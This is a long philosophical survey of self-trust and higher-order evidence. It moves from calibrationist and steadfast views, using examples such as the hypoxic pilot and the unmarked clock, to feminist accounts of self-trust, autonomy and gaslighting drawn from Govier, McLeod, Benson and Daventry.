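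A more serious difficulty is deciding whose record to use. Perhaps pilots at this altitude are right half the time, but pilots with twenty years' experience are right 70% of the time, and pilots doing short sums 85% of the time. Our pilot may belong to all three groups. The independence principle permits her to use everything she knows about her situation except whether the reasoning in question is sound. This favours the narrowest group that fits her. But narrow groups have short records, and the instrument view has no method for weighing a closer fit against a longer record. She will have to use her judgement, and two sensible pilots might reach different figures.

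She also has to consider how common each answer is, as Yoaav Isaacs has stressed. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 flights to Hawaii have enough fuel, and that impaired pilots are right half the time whether or not they have enough. Of the 900 pilots with enough fuel, 450 will conclude that they have enough, and so will 50 of the 100 who are short. So 450 of the 500 pilots who reach this conclusion are right, or 90%, even though impaired pilots are right only half the time overall. The drop to 0.5 in the original example is correct only if the two answers were equally likely to begin with. The pilot needs to consider how often people in her state are right *when they reach the conclusion she has reached*.

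Sliwa and Horowitz let a person with no information about her reliability assume that her reasoning works until she has evidence that it doesn't. They acknowledge that this oddly treats someone with no evidence about her reliability the same as someone with abundant evidence that she is perfectly reliable. Christensen, citing Foley, likewise suggests that people are entitled by default to trust their own thinking. So the instrument view does not replace Foley's starting point and probably depends on it.

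The two views also overlap more than the dramatic examples suggest. Christensen points out that we can vary Alicia's drug until it affects only one person in 10,000, or replace it with something that improves her reasoning, as coffee might. Her reliability doesn't stop being relevant at any obvious point in this series. Most people have some idea of how good they are at most of the things they do, so if confidence should match expected reliability, that applies to nearly every judgement, including those of people who are sober and well rested.

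### Anton and Ana

White's rule, which Sliwa and Horowitz call guess calibration, turns the instrument view into a formula. Write Cr(P) for an agent's credence in a claim P, and E(r) for her expected reliability about P, estimated independently of the reasoning in question:

*Guess calibration:* if you conclude that P, then Cr(P) = E(r).

White suggested this rule without fully endorsing it. Sliwa and Horowitz reject it because of what it implies about two colleagues. Anton is an anaesthetist who has to decide whether his patient needs dose A or dose B of a painkiller. He studies the medical evidence and correctly concludes that it strongly supports B. In the next room Ana studies the same evidence, misreads it and concludes that the right dose is A. Then the cook from the hospital cafeteria rushes in and confesses to having put mind-altering mushrooms in their food. Doctors who have eaten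 them choose the right dose only 60% of the time. (In fact the mushrooms were ordinary porcini, but nobody knows this.)

Under guess calibration, Anton should now be 0.6 confident in dose B and Ana should be 0.6 confident in dose A, and if they both comply, they are equally rational. This seems wrong, since Ana misread the evidence and Anton did not. In a simpler case, some evidence supports P to degree 0.8, and someone with no reason to doubt herself mistakenly becomes 0.8 confident that P is false. She complies perfectly with guess calibration, but it is hard to believe that her conclusion is rational.

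Christensen replies to this kind of objection that a rule for responding to news of one's own unreliability covers only that piece of evidence. Ana can respond well to the cook's confession and still be less rational than Anton, because she responded badly to the medical evidence. This reply is persuasive if guess calibration is a rule about what to do next. But White's formula states what Ana's credence should be once she has taken everything into account, and as a rule about that, it is too lenient toward her.

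Sliwa and Horowitz propose a different rule:

*Evidential calibration:* if your evidence favours P over not-P, then Cr(P) = E(r).

In this version of the view, the agent's expected reliability still determines how confident she should be, but the evidence determines which claim she should be confident in. The medical evidence favours dose B, so Anton and Ana should both be 0.6 confident in B. Anton is rational if he lowers his confidence in B to 0.6, but Ana is not rational if she ends up 0.6 confident in A, since that leaves her only 0.4 confident in B.

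Ana cannot follow this rule because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, she lacks the means to correct herself. She thinks the evidence favours A, and nothing the cook has told her shows which dose it really favours. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, compares the instruction to make your best attempt at multiplying 5 by 6 with the instruction to multiply them correctly. Anyone can follow the first, but a person who makes a mistake fails to follow the second, however hard she tries. He adds that if an agent could tell which answer her evidence supports, she could believe that answer and ignore her reliability.

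The rule also does not directly account for how strong the evidence is. If Anton's evidence had supported dose B to degree 0.7 instead of 0.99, the rule would still set his confidence at 0.6. Sliwa and Horowitz reply that even very strong evidence gives little protection against this kind of doubt. A mathematical proof supports its conclusion as strongly as anything could, but a mathematician who learns that she was drugged when she wrote it should still worry. They add that people with stronger evidence usually have a higher expected reliability, so the rule often reflects strength indirectly. Still, they grant that their rule respects the medical evidence only in a fairly weak sense.

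Bradley argues that nobody has to choose between these rules, because the meaning of "ought" depends on context, much as the meaning of "tall" does. A man who is tall for an ordinary person may be short for a basketball player. Bradley borrows a well-known example in which Bernard has good reason to believe that his glass contains gin, but it contains petrol. In one sense he ought to drink it, and in another he ought not to. Similarly, on Bradley's view, what Ana ought to believe depends on what is taken as given. Given only her medical evidence, she ought to have high confidence in B, which is the answer of those who think someone who reasons soundly may stay confident. Given her present beliefs, she ought to have 0.6 confidence in A, as guess calibration requires. Given all her evidence, she ought to have 0.6 confidence in B, as evidential calibration requires.

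His proposal explains why each answer has seemed obviously right to somebody, but it doesn't make them equally useful to someone deciding how far to rely on herself. If Ana has to give the injection within the minute, she can only start from what she now believes, so guess calibration is the best she can do. If she has time to go through the charts again or ask Anton, she should. Guess calibration is still useful then, because a confidence of 0.6 gives her good reason to check.

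### Roush's calibration curve

Both rules use a single figure for how often the agent is right. Most people, though, are surer of some judgements than others, and the gap between their confidence and their success can depend on how sure they are. Roush's rule takes this into account with a calibration curve, which gives the agent's success rate at each level of confidence:

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

Here P(q) is the agent's credence in a claim q, PR is an objective probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The formula means that when the agent's credence in q is x, the probability that q is true is y. She is perfectly calibrated if x equals y at every level of credence.

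Suppose a witness to a crime picks a man out of a line-up and is 90% sure of it. She then learns that people like her, in conditions like these, are right only 70% of the time when they feel 90% sure. The relevant point on her curve is x = 0.9, y = 0.7. Roush's rule, which she calls Cal, is:

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

The witness's new credence should therefore be 0.7. She is 0.9 confident that this is the man, and when she is that confident, the probability that she is right is 0.7. So, as far as she can tell, the probability that this is the man is 0.7. Her credence should match that probability because of David Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that people should be as confident of something as they think it is objectively likely. For example, someone who thinks a bent coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads should be 0.7 confident that it will.

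She should make this correction only once. The curve describes how confident people feel before they adjust for overconfidence, so it doesn't apply to her corrected confidence of 0.7. To correct again, she would need separate figures for how well people do after correcting themselves.

If she isn't sure about the curve, she can average as the radiologist did. If she thinks witnesses who feel 90% sure are equally likely to have an accuracy rate of 70% or 90%, her credence should be (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.8. She will always be somewhat unsure, since nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to know one person's curve for one kind of claim in one set of circumstances. Psychologists do have average curves, which tend to show overconfidence when people feel most sure.

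Roush's rule can also raise confidence. A doctor who is right 80% of the time when she feels 60% sure should raise her confidence to 80%. This is an important advantage, because a rule that could only lower confidence would promote caution rather than accuracy.

Roush's rule also gives more weight to the agent's evidence than evidential calibration does, since a witness who feels 60% sure starts from a different point on the curve than one who feels 90% sure. Ana can follow the rule by looking up how often people who have eaten the mushrooms are right when they feel as sure as she did, and adjusting her confidence in dose A to match. But it shares the main weakness of guess calibration. It starts from the agent's own interpretation of the evidence, so it corrects how sure Ana is but not her choice of dose.

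Another difficulty is technical. Roush assumes that rational credences obey the laws of probability and that people should update them by conditionalization. Under conditionalization, a person's new credence in a claim is her earlier credence in it on the supposition that what she has just learned is true. Alicia's premises logically guarantee her conclusion, so by the laws of probability, her credence in the conclusion must be 1 on the supposition that the premises are true. It remains 1 if we add the supposition that she has taken a drug. So if she is certain of her premises, conditionalization can never lower her credence in the conclusion to 0.7. Christensen accepts that in such cases the most rational credences will break the laws of probability. Roush's derivation depends on those laws, so it works better for the witness than for someone who may have made a mistake in logic or arithmetic.

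Ye discusses at length this conflict with conditionalization and the complaint that the view makes people ignore evidence. Ye concludes that these problems count against the traditional version of the instrument view but not against the basic idea. Ye instead defends "Evidence-Discounting Calibrationism", arguing that it is plausible in its own right and avoids both problems.

### Whether the view undermines itself

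People reach the instrument view by fallible reasoning, and many able philosophers reject it. Its defenders should presumably treat their own philosophical judgement as an instrument too, and if they do, they should become less confident in the view.

Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, gives the example of Connie, who is 0.99 confident that people should become less sure of a view when an equally capable thinker disagrees with them. Steadman, whom she considers as good a philosopher as herself, is just as confident that they should not. Connie follows her own view, and her confidence in it falls to 0.5. But now she thinks there is a 50% chance that Steadman is right, in which case she should have stayed at 0.99. If she averages the two recommendations, she gets (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.99), or about 0.75. Since she now considers her own view more probable, she should give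 more weight to its recommendation of 0.5, which lowers her confidence to about 0.62, and so on.

The series does converge. In a version Matt Weiner considered, Connie starts out certain, and her final confidence in her view, c, satisfies c = 0.5c + (1 − c), which gives c = 2/3. Christensen thinks something is still wrong, because the more probable Connie thinks her view is, the more this formula lowers her confidence in it. He blames the averaging rather than the view itself.

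Elga developed a more direct objection, which also applies to the pilot. The instrument view requires her to be 0.5 confident that she has enough fuel. Suppose she then learns that many good philosophers reject the instrument view, and she comes to doubt it, as the view itself requires. She now seems to have some reason to go back above 0.5. But the view still requires exactly 0.5, so following it has given her a reason to violate it. Elga argued that a method gives inconsistent advice if it recommends a rival method over itself.

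Elga's solution was to make an exception for beliefs about how to respond to disagreement. On his revised view, people should be completely certain about the correct way to respond, but give ground on almost everything else. He argued that this exception is not arbitrary, because every fundamental rule "must be dogmatic with respect to its own correctness" or it will run into the same inconsistency.

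Christensen agrees that the exception is not arbitrary, but he is uncomfortable with it. A philosopher reaches Elga's revised view through the same sort of difficult argument that has often misled her on other topics. To be certain of it while better philosophers disagree, she would have to think she is unusually reliable on this question or happened to be lucky this time. She has no independent grounds for thinking either, so her position would be much like that of the pilot who declares herself immune to hypoxia.

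Christensen also argues that the objection proves too much. Suppose a person thinks about a complex question for ten minutes, then learns that many people, most of them smarter than she is, have studied it for years and all reached the opposite conclusion. Surely she should become less confident. But people could disagree in the same way about any principle that requires this, so if Elga's argument works, it refutes even the principles that require this minimal humility.

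Christensen also argues that the view contradicts itself only if we add the principle that people's doubts about a rule should weaken their adherence to it. Without that principle, the pilot could doubt the instrument view and still keep her confidence at 0.5. He admits that something would be wrong with this, since she would be following a rule she no longer trusted. He explains that rationality involves several ideals, such as respecting evidence of one's own mistakes and keeping one's beliefs in line with what one thinks the evidence supports, and that in some situations nobody can satisfy them all. An ideal can still apply when we can't live up to it, and there may still be a best thing to believe.

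Christensen's answer is less tidy than Elga's but more believable. Elga avoids inconsistency by asking people to be certain about something when certainty is plainly unreasonable. Christensen's answer also has a drawback. Because it allows ideals to conflict, no simple formula will settle every case, and the rules above describe only one ideal among several.

To apply any of these rules, a person has to estimate her own reliability, and whatever distorts her judgement may also distort that estimate. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen describes Isaac, who is convinced that his country's president is a habitual liar. Isaac also knows that he loathes the president, so he should allow for this when he decides how far to trust his opinion. But the loathing may also lead him to overrate his own fairness and to dismiss the president's supporters as dupes. It seems clear that he should lower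 his confidence further to allow for this, but Christensen says he does not know how to calculate by how much, or where the corrections should stop.

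## The view that sound reasoning may keep its confidence

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to make corrections like Isaac's at all. On the steadfast view, what a person should believe depends on her evidence about the question itself and on whether she in fact reasoned well from it. If the pilot flying to Hawaii did her sums correctly, she may stay confident that she has enough fuel, even though the altimeter gives her reason to worry that her thinking is impaired.

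Tal gives the simplest argument for this view in *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?* Suppose the pilot learns that people at her altitude often botch their calculations. If she didn't botch hers, the news points her away from what her gauges support, so it is misleading. If she did, she should already have changed her mind on the basis of her gauges before she looked at the altimeter, so the news is superfluous. She doesn't know whether she botched her calculation, but she can work out that the news either misleads her or makes no difference to what she should believe.

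The argument also applies to more specific news. If a colleague tells her that she has overestimated her range by fifty miles, either the gauges already showed this or the colleague is wrong. Tal considers six kinds of news about one's own reasoning, including praise, and concludes that all of it is misleading or superfluous.

He compares the pilot to a traveller who has a moral duty to reach Rome and has accurate directions that she can easily follow. Someone offers her another set. She knows that these new directions either give a quicker route to Rome or lead to some random place. She should not switch, even if the new directions are probably fine.

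Tal acknowledges that the traveller can easily follow her directions, while the pilot has reason to wonder whether she has followed hers. He replies that this difference matters only to prudence. A person who wants to believe what her evidence supports would do well to heed news of her mistakes, just as she would do well to sleep properly, but on his view rationality requires neither. He also imagines Watson, who is so bad at weighing evidence that his hunches match it slightly more often than his reasoning does. Tal thinks Watson still should not form beliefs by following hunches.

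This example depends on how unreliable Watson's hunches are. If they had been right nine times in ten over a long career, it would be odd for him to ignore them. The main argument also assumes that the gauges alone settle what the pilot should believe about her fuel, which defenders of the instrument view deny. They count the altimeter reading as part of her evidence, and they think a misleading reading can change what she should believe, just as an honest but mistaken witness can change what a jury should believe. Tal would answer that a witness might have told the jury something both true and new, whereas news of bad reasoning can only repeat what the evidence already supports. But if the pilot has reasoned badly, the news is both true and new to her.

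### Mistakes about rationality

Suppose a pilot stays confident that she has enough fuel but also believes that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Philosophers call this combination epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement. Tal adapts an example from Horowitz in which a detective correctly concludes from the evidence that a suspect is guilty, then receives strong but misleading news that the same evidence points to innocence. If the detective accepts the news and keeps her belief, she has to think that her evidence is misleading and still arrest the suspect on that evidence.

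Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, starts from the premise that akrasia is always irrational, and derives the surprising thesis that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." The simplest case of the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the detective's evidence requires her to believe that the suspect is guilty.
2. Suppose rationality also permits her to believe, falsely, that she must not believe this.
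3. Then she could satisfy rationality by holding both beliefs at once.
4. But holding both is akratic, and therefore irrational.
5. So if the evidence requires the belief in guilt, rationality does not permit the false belief about what it requires.

It follows that nobody's total evidence can mislead them about what rationality requires, however many experts testify to the contrary. Brian Weatherson's case of Frances seems to be a counterexample. Frances rightly thinks that she should lie to an axeman who is looking for her flatmate, but brilliant Kantian professors have given her excellent reasons to think that lying is always wrong. Weatherson concludes that she should lie but should believe that she shouldn't. Titelbaum replies that her belief and her intention should match, because any reason to believe the professors is equally a reason to act as they advise, and any reason that requires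 her to lie is equally a reason to doubt them.

Titelbaum restricts his thesis to mistakes that a person could in principle correct by thinking alone. If Frank writes a rule of rationality on a napkin and someone misreads his handwriting, she may have a false belief about the rule without being irrational. Likewise, the pilot may rationally but falsely believe that she is short of oxygen, since that is a mistake about her body. But if she knows what her gauges read, she can't rationally hold the false belief that they don't support her conclusion. If an equally able co-pilot gets a different answer from the same readings, whichever of them judged the evidence correctly should stick to her answer.

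Titelbaum is asking which states of mind contain a rational flaw. He does not offer his thesis as advice, and he says explicitly that he is not assigning blame. This makes the thesis easier to believe, but less useful to the pilots. It would be hard to accept as advice, because the pilot who made the mistake will also think that she should stick to her answer.

### Rules and their exceptions

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, tries to write down the rules that a rational person follows, and concludes that someone whose reasoning was sound may keep her original belief despite evidence that her judgement may be impaired. She imagines a climber about to abseil in the Himalayas who has checked her anchor, her rope and the length of the drop several times, and then learns that she may have mild hypoxia. If her reasoning was valid, the rules of logic still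 require her to accept its conclusion, since a shortage of oxygen can't make a valid inference invalid. But those who think the news should shake her confidence must add a rule requiring her to suspend judgement, and she can't obey both.

One solution is to write all the exceptions into a master rule that specifies the right response to every possible situation. Lasonen-Aarnio imagines someone who is looking at a chart of this rule when a trustworthy oracle tells her that its entry for her current situation is wrong. This news seems like it should shake her confidence in the entry. A defender could leave the chart blank for such situations, but Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that anyone could state the resulting rule in a finite way, and it is hard to see how people could use it as a guide.

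Another solution is to accept that the climber faces a dilemma and will be irrational whatever she does. This fits Christensen's view that rational ideals can conflict, though he thinks lowering her confidence is still her best option. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that it can be the best option only if the rules are ranked. But the climber could also get evidence that the ranking is wrong, or that she is applying it badly. She would then need a further rule for choosing between rankings, and so on. The series either never ends or ends with a rule that no evidence can undermine.

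Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that we should give up the puzzle's assumption that evidence of a flaw in one's reasoning always makes it irrational to keep the belief. She admits that her argument is not conclusive, and Conee's *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* and Skipper's *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* defend the opposing position against her. Lasonen-Aarnio's strongest point is that if some rule must be immune to doubt, it might as well be the ordinary rule that the climber began with. Her complaint that the rules would be too messy to state is weaker, because people can follow rules that nobody can fully write down, such as those for when it is rude to interrupt.

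Her conclusion leads to level-splitting. On this view, the climber should believe that her rope is safe, because her evidence about the rope supports this, and also that she has probably reasoned badly, because her evidence about herself supports that. This has the advantage of using all her evidence, applying each part to the question it bears on. But it leaves her in the same position as the akratic detective, and critics add that it would let her build a false record of success by marking her own answers.

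### The unmarked clock

A mild form of level-splitting may be unavoidable, even for someone who makes no mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on higher-order evidence describes an example from Timothy Williamson in which Chloe is looking at an unmarked clock face. The clock's only hand jumps from minute to minute and is pointing to about 20 minutes past. She can't see well enough to be certain of the exact minute.

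To put numbers on this, suppose that wherever the hand is, her view of it warrants a credence of 0.6 in the true minute and 0.2 in the minute on either side. The hand is in fact at 20, and Chloe responds perfectly, with a credence of 0.6 in 20 and 0.2 each in 19 and 21. Now she asks herself how confident she *ought* to be that the hand is at 20. If it is at 20, the answer is 0.6. But she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it is at 19 or 21, and in that case she ought to have a credence of only 0.2 in 20. Her best estimate of the credence she ought to have is therefore:

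(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44

Chloe's credence that the hand is at 20 is 0.6, but her estimate of the right credence is 0.44. She can tell that her credence isn't too low and may well be too high. In fact it is exactly right, so lowering it to 0.44 would make it wrong. She also can't conclude that the hand must be at 20 from the fact that she is 0.6 confident it is. That would follow only if she were sure that she had responded correctly to what she saw.

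Some philosophers deny that the example is possible, because they think a rational person is always certain what her evidence is and what it supports. Titelbaum sets the example aside because Chloe is unsure what her evidence is, and his thesis does not cover that kind of mistake.

In *Evidence*, Dorst looks for a principle that allows people to doubt whether their credences are right but forbids the detective's kind of akrasia. The obvious candidate, adopting whatever credence one learns that one's evidence warrants, fails in the clock case. If Chloe learned that her evidence warranted a credence of exactly 0.2 that the hand was at 20, she could work out that it was at 19 or 21, so her credence in 20 should drop to 0.

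Dorst's solution, which he calls Trust, replaces the exact figure with a minimum. Write P(p) for the credence in p that a person's evidence warrants, whatever that is. In its simplest form, the principle is:

P(p | P(p) ≥ t) ≥ t

Under Trust, if you learn that your evidence warrants at least 70% confidence in something, you should be at least 70% confident in it. The full principle also covers what you should think after learning any further fact. Trust limits how far your beliefs can differ from your beliefs about your evidence. For example, if your evidence warrants at least 90% confidence that it warrants at least 90% confidence in rain, you must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confident of rain.

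Trust also works in the other direction, so it rules out the level-splitting pilot's confidence. Suppose she thinks her total evidence is equally likely to warrant 0.99 confidence that she has enough fuel or 0.99 confidence that she doesn't. Trust then requires her credence in each answer to be at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so she can be at most 0.505 confident that she has enough. But Trust doesn't settle whether she should have these doubts about her evidence. Titelbaum's pilot, who is certain that she has read the evidence correctly, can be 0.99 confident and still satisfy Trust.

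Dorst's main reason for accepting Trust is that evidence should be worth following. Suppose the clock is harder to read, so that Chloe's evidence warrants a credence of 0.4 in the true minute and 0.3 in each neighbour. Whenever the hand is on an even minute, she should be 60% confident that it is on an odd one, and vice versa. She could work out in advance that betting on the answer her evidence favoured would always lose. Dorst argues that no good theory of rationality would allow this. He proves that a person will always expect decisions based on her evidence to turn out at least as well as any fixed choice only if she obeys Trust.

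Trust leaves less room for self-doubt than it first appears to, though. Even in the easier version of the clock, Chloe is certain that the hand is at 19, 20 or 21. If it were at 19, she should be only 80% confident of that, because she should leave open the possibility that it is at 18. So she is certain of something while allowing that her evidence may not warrant certainty, and Trust rules this out. Dorst acknowledges that this restriction is controversial. Anyone who accepts Trust must reject my simple description of the clock, which seemed quite ordinary.

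### The charge of dogmatism

Critics usually complain that the steadfast pilot is dogmatic, because she carries on as if she had never looked at the altimeter.

Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that the pilot deserves criticism, but for her disposition rather than her belief. Someone who ignores evidence of her own impairment will do so even when she is impaired, and will often form false beliefs as a result. In this case, however, the pilot's evidence does support her belief. Similarly, a driver who habitually overtakes on blind bends is a bad driver even when the road ahead happens to be clear.

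Smithies, in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, agrees that the pilot's evidence still supports her conclusion, for the same reason that the climber's inference remains valid. But he thinks that a bad disposition also makes the belief defective. He gives the example of someone who believes that moderate amounts of red wine are good for him, and would go on believing it whatever new studies showed. This person doesn't know that his belief is true, even if the evidence favours it. The steadfast pilot has the same problem, since she would also ignore a co-pilot who pointed out a real mistake. Smithies says that she never knew she had enough fuel, even before she looked at the altimeter.

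He allows that an ideally rational thinker could remain steadfast. She would be perfectly sensitive to what her evidence supports, so she could keep her confidence when she had reasoned well without being disposed to keep it when she hadn't. Humans are not sensitive enough to do this. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* rejects even this concession, arguing that even a thinker who never made mistakes would be dogmatic if she dismissed evidence that she had made one. This seems right if she cannot know that she is infallible.

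Smithies's position is more helpful than Lasonen-Aarnio's for questions about self-trust. A person who relies on her own judgement depends on a disposition, so hearing that her latest conclusion is fine won't reassure her much if the disposition that produced it is bad.

### The archer's choice of shots

Ernest Sosa's work on competence helps explain what the steadfast pilot lacks. In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), Sosa compares judgement to archery. A skilful shot may hit the target without hitting it *because of* the skill. If one gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits by luck. Sosa calls a shot apt when it succeeds because of the archer's competence, and he thinks a person has knowledge of a basic kind when her belief is true because of her competence.

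A hunter also has to choose which shots to take. She may hit a distant deer in failing light through skill, even though the shot was too risky to attempt. She may also choose a shot sensibly and miss because of a sudden gust. The best kind of shot, which Sosa calls fully apt, succeeds through her skill, guided by her competent judgement that it was within her powers.

In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa adds that full competence requires skill, being in the right shape, and a suitable situation. A good driver who is drunk has the skill but is in no shape to use it, and a sober one may be unable to control the car on ice. A pilot who is short of oxygen is like the drunk driver. If instead the altimeter is faulty and the pilot is unimpaired, her conclusion about the fuel is apt, because she got it right through her skill at arithmetic. But if she ignores the altimeter, she hasn't competently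 judged that she is fit to calculate, so her continued confidence is not fully apt.

The pilot still doesn't have to prove her fitness before every calculation. Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations* (2021) allows people to take normal background conditions for granted. A baseball player at a night game doesn't have to check that the floodlights will stay on before he tries to catch the ball. He could not take the lights for granted if they had started to flicker, and the pilot likewise cannot take her fitness for granted once she has seen the altimeter reading.

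Like the steadfast philosophers, Sosa thinks that actual competence matters, not just evidence of it. But he requires competence at judging one's own limits as well as at the task. Low oxygen can impair both, so a pilot can lose the ability to judge what she is fit to attempt and not realise it.

### Whether the pilot should fly on

A steadfast pilot does not have to fly out over the Pacific. Even if she is 99% confident that she has enough fuel, a one in a hundred chance of running out is far too high when she can easily land and refuel. A case with lower stakes is therefore a better test of the steadfast view.

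Lasonen-Aarnio describes two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic. One gets 457 and the other gets 459. Suppose the first friend was 99% sure of her answer before she heard the other, and someone now offers her a bet that wins £1 if she is right and loses £9 if she is wrong. At 99% confidence, the bet is worth 0.99 × £1 − 0.01 × £9 = £0.90, so she should take it. At 50% confidence, it is worth 0.5 × £1 − 0.5 × £9 = −£4, so she should refuse.

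If she holds firm and bets in a hundred such disagreements, and is right in fifty, she will lose £400. A defender of the steadfast view can reply that it permits her to stay confident only when she has reasoned well, and that if she bet only then, she would win £50. In Schoenfield's terms, though, betting only when she has reasoned well is the best plan to follow, not the best plan to make.

Tal's distinction between rationality and prudence does not help the pilot much, because whatever answer her gauges support, she still has to decide how far to rely on her own. The sensible course is to descend to thicker air and redo the calculation, or to radio the figures to someone on the ground, whose reasoning the altitude cannot affect.

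## The view that self-trust is a form of self-respect that depends on others

Several philosophers, many of them feminists, think self-trust is a form of self-respect in which a person treats herself as entitled to judge and to answer for what she does. They also think that people develop this attitude through the way others treat them, and can lose it in the same way. If a woman's husband or colleagues keep telling her that she can't think straight, she may lower her estimate of how often she is right, and she may also stop seeing herself as someone whose judgement counts. These philosophers think an account of self-trust has to explain this second loss, which an altimeter can't cause even if it gives a pilot reason to doubt her arithmetic.

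### Govier's conditions and McLeod's patients

*Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem* (Govier 1993) models self-trust on trust in another person, as Dormandy does. Someone who trusts herself has a positive sense of her own motives and competence, is willing to depend on herself, and accepts that this makes her vulnerable. For example, a woman who leaves a steady job to start a business trusts herself in this sense if she thinks her reasons are good and that she can run the business, stakes her savings on her own judgement, and accepts that she may let herself down. Govier allows that a person can have too much self-trust, but she considers a core of it essential to autonomy, which means living by motives, reasons and values that are one's own.

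According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Govier and Carolyn McLeod both think that people must be able to trust themselves to act autonomously before they will be motivated to do so. If the woman expected all her decisions to turn out badly, she would have little reason to make any. If she made none, she would have no mistakes of her own to learn from. This is a good argument for a minimum of self-trust, but it doesn't show how confident she should be that the business will succeed.

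In *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy*, McLeod (1999) drew on a clinical placement in reproductive medicine and on women's accounts of miscarriage, infertility treatment and prenatal diagnosis. McLeod describes self-trust as optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity. It includes trusting oneself to stand up for what one values most.

One of the women, Lee, was a nurse and counsellor who began infertility treatment confident about how much she was willing to go through. She never knew who would examine her next, and when she asked for what she needed, the staff labelled her a problem. Because of past trauma, she asked before an operation how many people would be in the room, and the doctor told her three. She counted eight, some of them cleaning instruments and laughing while she lay with her lower body exposed. She looked to the doctor for help, but he or she defended the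 staff. Lee begged the anaesthetist to knock her out, and later wished she had got up and left.

Nobody forced Lee to stay, but McLeod says Lee could not muster the will to leave. Her judgement was apparently sound. She had foreseen what would distress her, had asked the right question in advance, and knew which medicine she would have taken beforehand if anyone had told her to expect a catheter. But she could no longer trust herself to act on what she knew. Writers on medical ethics usually say that patients are vulnerable and so need trustworthy doctors. McLeod adds that patients need to be able to trust themselves, and that doctors should respect and support that self-trust.

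McLeod thinks that self-trust can be unjustified and self-distrust justified. She offers what she calls a feminist, social theory of when each is justified, and she treats both as skills. She lists several things that weaken patients' self-trust, including shaming, fear that the staff will abandon them, and doctors' dismissal of what women know from experience of their own bodies. None of these is evidence that a patient judges badly, so self-distrust that comes only from them is hard to justify. When patients trust themselves too much, McLeod recommends that doctors try to persuade them in ways that preserve their integrity. A doctor can therefore respect a patient's self-trust while disagreeing with her.

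### Benson's argument from gaslighting

Many theories of freedom don't require self-respect. Allen (2008), in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, defends the theory that a person acts freely if and only if she would accept, on reflection, the process by which she came to have her motive. On this theory the motive can be anything, so people can freely choose strange or self-destructive lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* calls theories of this kind procedural. It illustrates their main difficulty with Thomas Hill's example of a wife who moves to a new city for her husband's job, buys the clothes he prefers and counts her own interests as less important than his. Because she wholeheartedly prefers this life, some popular theories imply that she is autonomous.

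Paul Benson begins his argument against procedural theories with the 1944 film *Gaslight*. A husband tricks his wife into thinking that she is losing her mind, so that she won't realise he is after something valuable hidden in their house. Procedural theories can explain why she isn't free, because if she knew about the trick, she would reject the way she came to distrust herself.

Benson then changes the story so that the husband is a respected Victorian doctor who sincerely attributes his wife's distress to a defect in her mind, in line with the medical opinion of the time. She believes him, feels unworthy to act in front of others, and stops seeing people. Nobody has tricked her, and she has respectable reasons for her belief, so Benson thinks she would accept, on reflection, how she came to hold it. She would then be free according to procedural theories, but she seems no freer than the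 wife in the film.

Benson concludes that both women have lost the sense of being worthy to act that he considers necessary for free agency. A person has this sense when she regards herself as competent to answer for her conduct by standards she thinks others might appropriately apply to it. The doctor's wife can still remember, perceive and reason. But she expects any explanation she gives to be a madwoman's, so she avoids situations where she might have to give one.

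Allen replies that the wife would not accept the process if she learned that the diagnosis was false. He sees that this reply needs a restriction, since a man who takes an umbrella because of a mistaken weather forecast has also acted on false information, yet is perfectly free. He argues that the forecast leaves the man's ability to deliberate intact, while the diagnosis damages the wife's "primary self-esteem", her ability to evaluate her own abilities, character and conduct. Without it, she lacks the confidence to deliberate properly. Benson answered, in correspondence with Allen, that the wife still has her deliberative skills and has only stopped trusting herself to use them well. Allen responds that she can't use them for any important decision, such as whom to spend time with.

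Allen has probably saved the procedural theory, but only by making some confidence in oneself a precondition of deliberating freely. His real disagreement is with Benson's claim that this confidence must concern answering to other people. He imagines Friedrich, who considers himself a hopeless misfit and becomes a hermit, as he had long ago resolved to do if society became intolerable. Friedrich can't explain his decision to anyone, but he can still measure his conduct against his own ideals, and Allen thinks he acts freely. The example is less decisive than it looks, because Benson's condition concerns standards that Friedrich himself thinks others might appropriately apply. If Friedrich thinks his neighbours are judging him by the wrong standards, he may still regard himself as able to meet the right ones.

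Daventry's *Seeing Oneself as a Source of Reasons* raises the harder problem that people who suffer gaslighting often hold themselves answerable to an extreme degree. In the film, the husband plants his watch in his wife's purse, and she blames herself for stealing it. In another case, which Daventry takes from Kate Abramson, a senior academic slaps a junior colleague on the bottom, and others in the department tell her to have some sympathy for an old man. She decides that she owes him her silence. Benson could reply that accepting blame is different from being able to answer for oneself, since the wife can't explain a theft she doesn't remember. But that reply doesn't cover the junior colleague, who could explain her decision.

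Daventry proposes that victims of gaslighting come to believe, falsely, that they are not a source of reasons in some domain. The wife stops treating her memories as reasons for belief. The academic knows what happened, but stops thinking that her own boundaries give other people a reason to respect them. This seems a better description of the academic than Benson's. It also fits people who haven't been gaslit. Daventry tells the true story of Jane Mickelson, who visited a man she barely knew and found herself at a party for their wedding, which had never taken place. She had learned as a child to put other people's comfort first, and for the whole weekend she pretended to be his wife. She had no doubt that she was unmarried, but her own wishes didn't seem to her to count.

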